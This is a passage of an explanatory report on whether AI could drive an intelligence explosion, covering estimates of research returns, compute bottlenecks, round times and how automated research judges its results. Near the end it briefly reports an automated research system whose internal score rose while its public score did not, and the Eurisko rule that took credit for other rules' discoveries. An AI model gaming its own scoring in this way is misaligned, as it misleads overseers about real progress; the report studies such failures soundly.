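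But Erdil and colleagues tested how well these data support the equation, and couldn't rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The figure is therefore unreliable even for the economy it describes. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out the explosion either, since β can be well above 0 and still be smaller than λ. To support his objection, Thorstad would need evidence that ideas in AI research get harder to find faster than a growing AI workforce can make up for.

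The equation L = C × A treats a better AI as merely a larger number of AIs. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or labour explosion, and considers it a lower bound, since AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the equation may be too optimistic, because if some research needs an ability that the AIs lack, more copies won't supply it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

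### Estimates for software

Most studies estimate the ratio λ/β rather than r. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, this ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. It is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, so it shows whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply. For example, a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to an r of 1.2 when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, but to an r of only 1.1 when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

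The most detailed data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish, taken between 2013 and 2024, to estimate how much less computing it needed over time to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives a ratio of 0.83 and an r of 0.92. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort would have given a ratio of 2.4, so the choice of statistical method determines whether the same data imply a slowdown or an explosion.

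For four other fields, the only data available were an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers. In computer vision, for instance, the computing needed for a given result had halved every nine months. The estimates for these fields combine such figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β.

Forethought compared progress in several fields with the growing number of researchers. It estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training them and just under four for running them. It concluded that software was probably improving fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Later estimates appear in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

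| Source | What improved | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
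| Forethought | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The studies also share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both Forethought papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes its value of 1.25 from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the underlying parameter.

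Measuring research effort is especially hard. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing, which leaves out relevant work in other fields. The transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, an idea inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only the staff and computers of AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimated returns. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

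More years of the same kind of data might not help much. Research effort and results often grow together so smoothly that statistical methods can't separate λ from β. The US productivity figures cover 67 years, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculate that they provide only about as much information for separating the two as three independent observations would.

The equation may also fail when AI takes over the research. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion could multiply the workforce a thousandfold within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

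Tadepalli's estimate, published in October 2026, is the most recent and avoids one of these problems. In this model, AI can do some research tasks and people must do the rest. An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the remaining human work limits the pace of research, and if it only takes on new tasks, the same AI labour is spread across more of them.

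Tadepalli estimated how quickly AI takes on new tasks from the length of task that models complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for a little under half of the growth. Given how research work seems to divide into short and long tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting ratio is 3.45, which is above 1, but the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

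Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. It grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives the ratio of 1.07. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49% of cases. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and leaves out experiment compute, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency growth is the measurement that matters most. Progress accelerated in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold.

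### If ideas need experiments

An AI researcher who thinks of a new training method has to train a model to find out whether it works. If AI labour grows a thousandfold while compute for experiments stays the same, most new ideas may have to wait to be tested. This constraint is missing from the argument for r = 1 + λ − β, in which labour is the only input to research.

How much the shortage matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. More thought could make up for some of them, for example by catching bugs before a run starts or by getting more information out of each result. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0 means that labour can't replace experiments at all, and an infinite elasticity means that it can replace them completely. A common formula for total research effort, with equal weight on both inputs, is

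research effort = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where E is experiment compute, L is labour, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows what happens when labour grows and experiment compute does not.

| Labour grows | Infinite elasticity | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Elasticity of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.5 times the effort | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | no change |
| 1,000-fold | 500 times | 32 times | 10 times | no change |
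| 1,000,000-fold | 500,000 times | 1,000 times | 24 times | no change |
| Without limit | no limit | no limit | 32 times | no change |

Below an elasticity of 1, no amount of labour can push research effort past a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses the same value of ρ and finds that even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AIs would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. This one-time speed-up would fit a year of progress into about 12 days, but adding more AI labour would eventually stop making progress any faster.

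Nobody knows the true elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, the two replace each other easily. The other version accounts for frontier experiments needing more and more computing power, so a company with far more chips may not be able to run many more experiments. In that version, the elasticity is close to 0. They had only limited data on research computing and wages, and would like to settle the question with randomised trials.

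Even an elasticity of 1, which imposes no ceiling, could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, doubling AI labour alone adds only a third as much, in percentage terms, as doubling both. The returns parameter then becomes 1 + λ/3 − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, it drops from 1.2 to 0.8, and ten doublings take 242 months instead of 70. The same correction divides Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ/β by three, which puts all of them below 1. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

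Forethought replies that better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the company can run twice as many. In the formula, E then grows along with L. Doubling both doubles research effort whatever the elasticity, so r goes back to 1 + λ − β.

This is a good reply if small experiments are enough. But if researchers must test ideas at nearly the size of the largest models, they may use each efficiency gain to train a better model on the same number of chips, which leaves the number of full-sized tests unchanged. Some evidence suggests that size matters a great deal. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything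 else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

That history may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies were buying ever more chips, so they had little reason to look for methods other than those that work well at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers might look for those other methods and find more of them.

Past progress also suggests that the elasticity is not low. The balance between researchers and computing power has changed by orders of magnitude, and if neither could replace the other, the scarcer one should have nearly halted progress, which did not happen. This argument is stronger for computing power in general than for frontier-scale experiments, because the number of those a company can run may have changed much less.

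The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and by checking which small-scale improvements survive in larger models. Until someone runs these tests, the compute objection makes an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips doubtful but does not rule it out.

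### What each step in the loop would have to contribute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to choose a formula for labour and computing power. They break the feedback loop into steps and ask how strongly each step responds to the one before it. Better algorithms produce more capable models, these increase research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself, with no extra people or chips, if

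(returns to research effort) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each term is the percentage change in a result divided by the percentage change in its cause. The returns to research effort are λ/β, as before. Because the terms multiply, one weak step can stop the acceleration no matter how strong the others are.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the returns to research effort at 1 because efficiency and effort had both roughly tripled each year. The self-improvement loop then sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

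Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to software engineers was still uncertain. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a ninefold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

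The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't increase total research effort by the same factor. Both points support the conclusion, but it still depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If efficiency grew that fast and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8% per point, and 9% would be enough. Gains from the most recent models could also be much larger than the average over 16 points.

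Passing the threshold once would not guarantee lasting acceleration. It might produce only a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the process no longer needed any computing power, training would only become twice as efficient. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is a small example, since it affected only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

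Companies can also overcome some limits by spending money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in one version of their model, where it can sustain acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. But they expect this loop to work more slowly because building data centres takes time.

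### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the same balance in a way that resembles the multiplication factor in Fermi's pile. The recursive reproduction number is

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much one extra unit of capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the share of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The hardening rate, σ, is how much each unit of progress lowers productivity because the remaining ideas are harder. If the whole gain reaches the next system (χ = 1) and a and σ stay constant, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R is λ/β.

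Suppose an extra unit of capability could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that gain reaches the next system, and harder ideas reduce productivity by 8%. R is then 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, and the effect of any single improvement shrinks over successive rounds. If the company gets better at using its AI's results and 90% of the gain gets through, R rises to about 1.13 and the effect of even a small improvement grows, although the AI is no more capable than before. A company could therefore cross the threshold of R = 1 without a notably intelligent model, or remain below it even with a superhuman one.

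Burtsev also shows that, in the simplest version of the model, the baseline productivity of research has no effect on R. If a company doubles this baseline by hiring people or buying computers, progress becomes faster, but it also uses up the easier ideas faster, so both sides of the balance grow together. This is the difference between k and r again. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that AI is amplifying its own improvement. Amplification can also be mistaken for ordinary progress, because it may be very slow just above the threshold.

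Feedback can speed up progress substantially without becoming self-amplifying. Without feedback, Burtsev's model reaches human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback, with R always below 1, shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback Burtsev tried, the model reaches human level after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates.

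In all these examples, the amplification is temporary. Under the model's assumptions, any one approach to AI has a limit, and ideas become much harder to find as the system approaches it, so R eventually falls below 1, however strong the feedback was. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of amplification. The model is compatible with both Thorstad's objection and an explosion, because diminishing returns might end the amplification only after AI has gone far beyond human ability.

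R can also be above 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose an industry has two companies, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.7 units at the same company in the next round and 0.4 units at the other, through published research or departing staff. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but each unit leads to 1.1 units across the industry. Measurements from a single company would not show that R is above 1 for the industry.

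## How long each round of improvement takes

In the power-law model, improvement is continuous, and every small gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to find a change, test it, often train a new model, and then use that model for research. Ord calls the length of one such round the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In his August 2026 paper, he argues that leaving it out makes infinite growth look much easier to achieve than it is.

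A model of repeated improvement can sometimes leave out the time each round takes without doing harm. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the feedback well enough. In AI development, each step can last months or years, so the delay may be too long to leave out.

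### Why rounds of fixed length can't produce infinite growth

Suppose the speed of progress is the square of the capability level A (r = 2), A starts at 1, and a round takes six months. If we measure time t in rounds, the continuous equation gives A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one round. If the improvement arrives only at the end of each round, the level follows Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ² instead.

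| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | 1 | 2 | infinite | – | – | – | – |
| Improvement in rounds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |

Growth in rounds is still faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, and this would be true of any other formula for the gains:

1. If every round takes six months, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date.
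2. Each round adds a finite amount.
3. A finite number of finite amounts has a finite total.

The argument also works if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Growth can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit before that date. Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on would fit, because they add up to 24 months. If the nth round takes 12/n months, giving rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, the rounds also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first thousand take seven and a half years, and the total keeps growing without limit.

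Ord turns this into a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, capability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. A process that fails one can't make up for it by exceeding the other, however far. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2ᴬ. Starting from 1, A passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years but never becomes infinite. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, then A gains less than 8 points in the first seven years but becomes infinite after about a century. Whether growth becomes infinite is therefore a poor guide to how soon it would matter.

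The theorem concerns generation time (how long each round takes), which is easy to confuse with doubling time (how long capability takes to double). If every round takes a year and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. As this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but capability stays finite because there is still only one round a year.

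### Faster than exponential, but finite

In the power-law model, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time. Other continuous equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at all times. For example, if A increases at a rate proportional to A × log A, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows. But a little duplicated effort would push growth out of this narrow range.

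If improvement happens in separate rounds, growth is faster than exponential when each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, or when the rounds get shorter. It becomes infinite only if the length of the rounds also falls towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, so he expects an intelligence explosion to be faster than exponential but not infinite. He doesn't show that an explosion will happen, because the percentage gain per round could just as well shrink.

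*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a continuous equation that includes a delay. In its model, AI researchers are only as good as the software was some months earlier, while the difficulty of the next idea depends on the newest software. With a ratio λ/β of 1.39 and no delay, efficiency in the paper's example becomes infinite after about 17 months. Any fixed delay prevents this. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had become a thousand times as efficient would be a million times as efficient 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed, but some changes to the code around a model take effect almost at once.

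### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff published an early model of an intelligence explosion in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings finish by the end of year 4.

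Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce the new chips.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Months needed without a floor | Months needed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 times | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 times | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 | 48 |
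| 10 | 1,024 times | just under 48 | 63 |
| 20 | about a million times | just under 48 | 93 |

The two columns are identical up to month 45. After that, the version with a floor doubles four times a year, eight times as often as at the start. This is steady exponential growth of 16-fold a year. Ord warns that progress can be dangerous without heading towards infinity, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

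Solomonoff's own model was more gradual. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the point where AI matches the whole community of human computer scientists. Let c be the size of the combined community, with the human one counting as 1, x the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on new machines. Then

growth of c = R × x, and percentage growth of x = 17.3% × c

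The 17.3% makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size. If spending is high enough to buy the equivalent of the human community every year at the starting price (R = 1), c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. At a hundredth of that spending, it takes about 21.5 years. This is less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling prices rather than from spending.

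Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that his own equations relied on the cost of computing continuing to fall. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely. His model leaves out the growing difficulty of developing faster chips.

### Typical round times

Rounds in AI development range from seconds to decades, by Ord's estimate, depending on what changes.

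| What changes | Rough time for one round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| The code around the model | Seconds to hours | Running the new version on test tasks |
| Further training of an existing model | Weeks to months | Training and evaluation |
| A new base model, trained from scratch | Several months to over a year | Research, then a long training run |
| More chips and data centres | Years | Manufacturing and construction |
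| New chip-making technology | Decades | Developing, for instance, a successor to the ultraviolet light process that prints today's best chips |

When the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code, a round took about four hours. For larger changes, outsiders have to rely mostly on model release dates, which are easy to misread. The Chinese technology site 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), calculated that Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days on average in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half, up to 22 September. The average seems to have fallen because Anthropic was releasing more kinds of model, since successors within the Opus series came no faster. According to the dates in the same article, Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5.

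Another common measure is how long the best model stays ahead. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. This partly measures competition. If four companies each take eight months to produce a new model and stagger their releases, a new model can take the lead every two months.

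New base models are much rarer than model releases. According to AI News (2026), GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, was OpenAI's first retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier, in February 2025. In between, OpenAI released several models built on its existing base models.

### Why the fastest loops change the least

An AI can rewrite the code around itself in seconds because it doesn't have to change the network, the training data, the chips or anything else. Ord expects an AI that repeats only this kind of rewrite to run out of useful changes quickly, which may have happened to the hyperagents.

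Suppose better code can at most double what a company gets out of any one model. An AI might achieve this doubling in a week, but then it wouldn't have much left to improve until the next model arrived. In the long run, the pace of improvement depends on how quickly new models arrive, however fast the AI rewrites the code. Similarly, better training methods may eventually have to wait for better chips.

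The slowest rounds of improvement, those that rely on building ever larger data centres, may be getting slower. The research group Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of a company's computing adds about a year to the time needed to build it. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's growth would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

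### Whether training can become much faster

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would not have to wait for new chips, but it might still have to wait for training runs, the largest of which can take three months or more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider training runs the most important of the slow processes and say there is no direct evidence of how much they would slow progress.

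Such delays could have a large effect. In a calculation that leaves them out, Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months and that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, and a doubling takes only two weeks. If a training run still took three months, efficiency would double about six times during one run, while AIs trained before the run did the research. The calculation assumes that each doubling speeds up the next, which could happen only if the AIs can benefit from new software without being retrained.

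Some improvements do work this way. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and better efficiency can let more copies of an existing model run on the same chips. They don't know how far either approach can go.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the best-developed case that training wouldn't stop an explosion. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before research becomes twice as fast. To make each full round of improvement twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time. One more doubling of efficiency is enough, if the company uses it to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of improvement therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and progress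 still accelerates.

The delay is greater if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have had time to shorten their training runs. In one of Forethought's examples, an explosion that would take 5 months without retraining takes 16 months if the initial run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

These examples do end in infinite growth, which is consistent with Ord's theorem because nothing in them limits how short training can become. Forethought acknowledges that training might not divide well enough among many chips. Each update in a run starts from the weights the previous one produced, so additional chips can process more examples per update, but the updates still have to happen in order. Liu and colleagues add that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next, and that the cost of checking each new system may rise.

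So far, companies have been making training runs longer. Epoch AI found that since 2020 the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It expects this to end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't pay. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better algorithms and chips. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, a run of L years is worth

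L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, g is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months.

By the same formula, if algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about one month. Companies would then have a strong reason to shorten their runs, so the past trend is weak evidence about training during an explosion. Forethought is probably right that runs would become much shorter, though Ord is probably right that they couldn't become arbitrarily short. The minimum length matters a great deal because, if every round doubles capability, a three-month minimum allows 16-fold growth a year and a one-month minimum allows 4,096-fold.

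### Four phases and several ceilings

If generation time has a floor and capability has a ceiling, Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through four phases, which he numbers from 0:

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do all the research | Exponential |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work, and rounds become shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | AI does all the research, and rounds can't get any shorter | Exponential, but much steeper than in phase 0 |
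| 3 | Capability approaches a ceiling | Slows down and levels off |

With a floor, Solomonoff's example stays in phase 1 until month 45 and then enters phase 2. Growth in phase 2 is exponential only if every round brings the same percentage gain.

Phase 3 could begin at very different levels, because Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
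- The matter and energy within reach limit how much intelligence anyone can build, even with the best possible design.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far below what another kind of algorithm could achieve with the same computing power.
- The available training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
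- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it before it reaches any of these limits.

An intelligence explosion that stopped at the limits of neural networks or training data could produce something much less capable than an almost perfect reasoner. People often picture the almost perfect reasoner because they assume that only the first ceiling matters. The level at which an explosion ends could also depend on the kind of AI it started with.

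A ceiling is hard to see from below. In the standard equation for growth that levels off,

speed of progress = k × A × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling.

### What past returns can't show

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't show whether capability will become infinite, unless we already know what formula its growth follows. Both conditions in his theorem depend on all future rounds, and returns could later strengthen or fade. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the power-law model, a rising growth rate means that capability will become infinite. But if the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability is about 310 times as high after a year and never becomes infinite.

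Ord would still treat measured returns as evidence, with r above 1 counting for an explosion and r below 1 counting against it. But he would also want to know how r is changing and how far generation times can fall.

Even someone who knew the right formula might be late to notice that progress was speeding up. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer with much more information than real observers have. This observer sees every new idea arrive, knows how often ideas arrived at the start, and has to decide whether they are arriving at a steady rate or speeding up by a known amount. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas to decide with a 5% chance of error. That takes under seven months, with about ten months left before their model without delays reaches infinity. If each idea doubles the software's efficiency, nine ideas are enough, but they take more than 17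 months to arrive, leaving less than two months on average.

Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues propose mandatory reports on a wider range of indicators, including how much training runs and experiments hold progress back. Release dates would not be enough, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A report would have to give the dates when each model started doing research and when its successor took over.

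## Choosing experiments and judging results

Shorter rounds of improvement help only if the system keeps the right changes. If it can't tell a better version from one that scored well by luck, shorter rounds only make it accumulate mistakes faster.

Recognising an improvement is easy when a computer can score it. A new program that does the same job correctly in half the time is better, and anyone can confirm this by timing it. It is much harder to judge whether a research question matters or whether a surprising finding is real. The answer may take months to emerge, and experts may disagree about it even then.

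### Tasks with a score

Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean that Claude could make real training 52 times as fast. But every model started with the same code, and in less than a year Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it.

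In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The worst expected result (the floor) was the weak model's own performance, and the best (the ceiling) was that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score was

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, those results would be 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

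The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and their computing cost about $18,000. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Their high score therefore showed that they had solved the problem as the researchers set it up, but not that they had found a method Anthropic could rely on.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while largely preserving the models' general ability. The agents proposed both the training methods and the data, and their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained against,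 so they were not limited to particular tests. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure, so the study doesn't show whether agents could notice a new kind of failure and work out how to measure it.

### Telling an improvement from luck

Even a task with a score requires some judgement, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to an error of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points. The average error over those eight runs had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target, which cut the chance of passing by luck to about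 one in a thousand.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since two runs of the same model ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large for such variation to explain.

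Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed mainly in how they tested the ideas. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or rejected an idea because their code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated tests that had borderline results and reconsidered earlier decisions after each new change. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that improved the result together, even though either change alone made it worse.

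### How mistakes carry into later rounds

Suppose a system tests 100 proposed changes. In its test, 80% of the useful changes pass, and so do 5% of the useless ones. Early on, 10 of the 100 changes are useful. Later, when good ideas are harder to find, only 2 in 100 are.

| | 10 useful proposals | 2 useful proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Useful changes accepted | 8 | 1.6 |
| Useless changes accepted | 4.5 | 4.9 |
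| Share of accepted changes that are useless | 36% | 75% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but a far larger share of the changes the system approves are useless in the second. The system would therefore have to get better at judging changes just to keep that share from rising. If it approved only one in a thousand useless changes and still approved 80% of the useful ones, the share in the second column would drop to about 6%. But a stricter test usually needs more training runs, which use computing power.

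If the system accepts a bad change, it may adjust later changes to fit it, which makes the bad change hard to remove. If the bad change affects how the system scores its own work, as with the Eurisko rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries, the system may also misjudge everything that comes afterwards. Keeping old versions helps only if something eventually reveals the mistake.

A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes such a mistake. In the third round of an automated research project, the system's internal score jumped to 0.93 while its score on a public leaderboard stayed at 0.85. The system had improved on its own test but not on the real task, and without the public score the round would have looked like a great success. In the fourth round the system changed strategy, and its public score rose to 0.86.

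A system's review of its own work can't always replace this kind of outside check. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that language models sometimes make their answers worse when asked to correct them, but that reliable information about where the errors are can improve the result.

### Reinventing a training method

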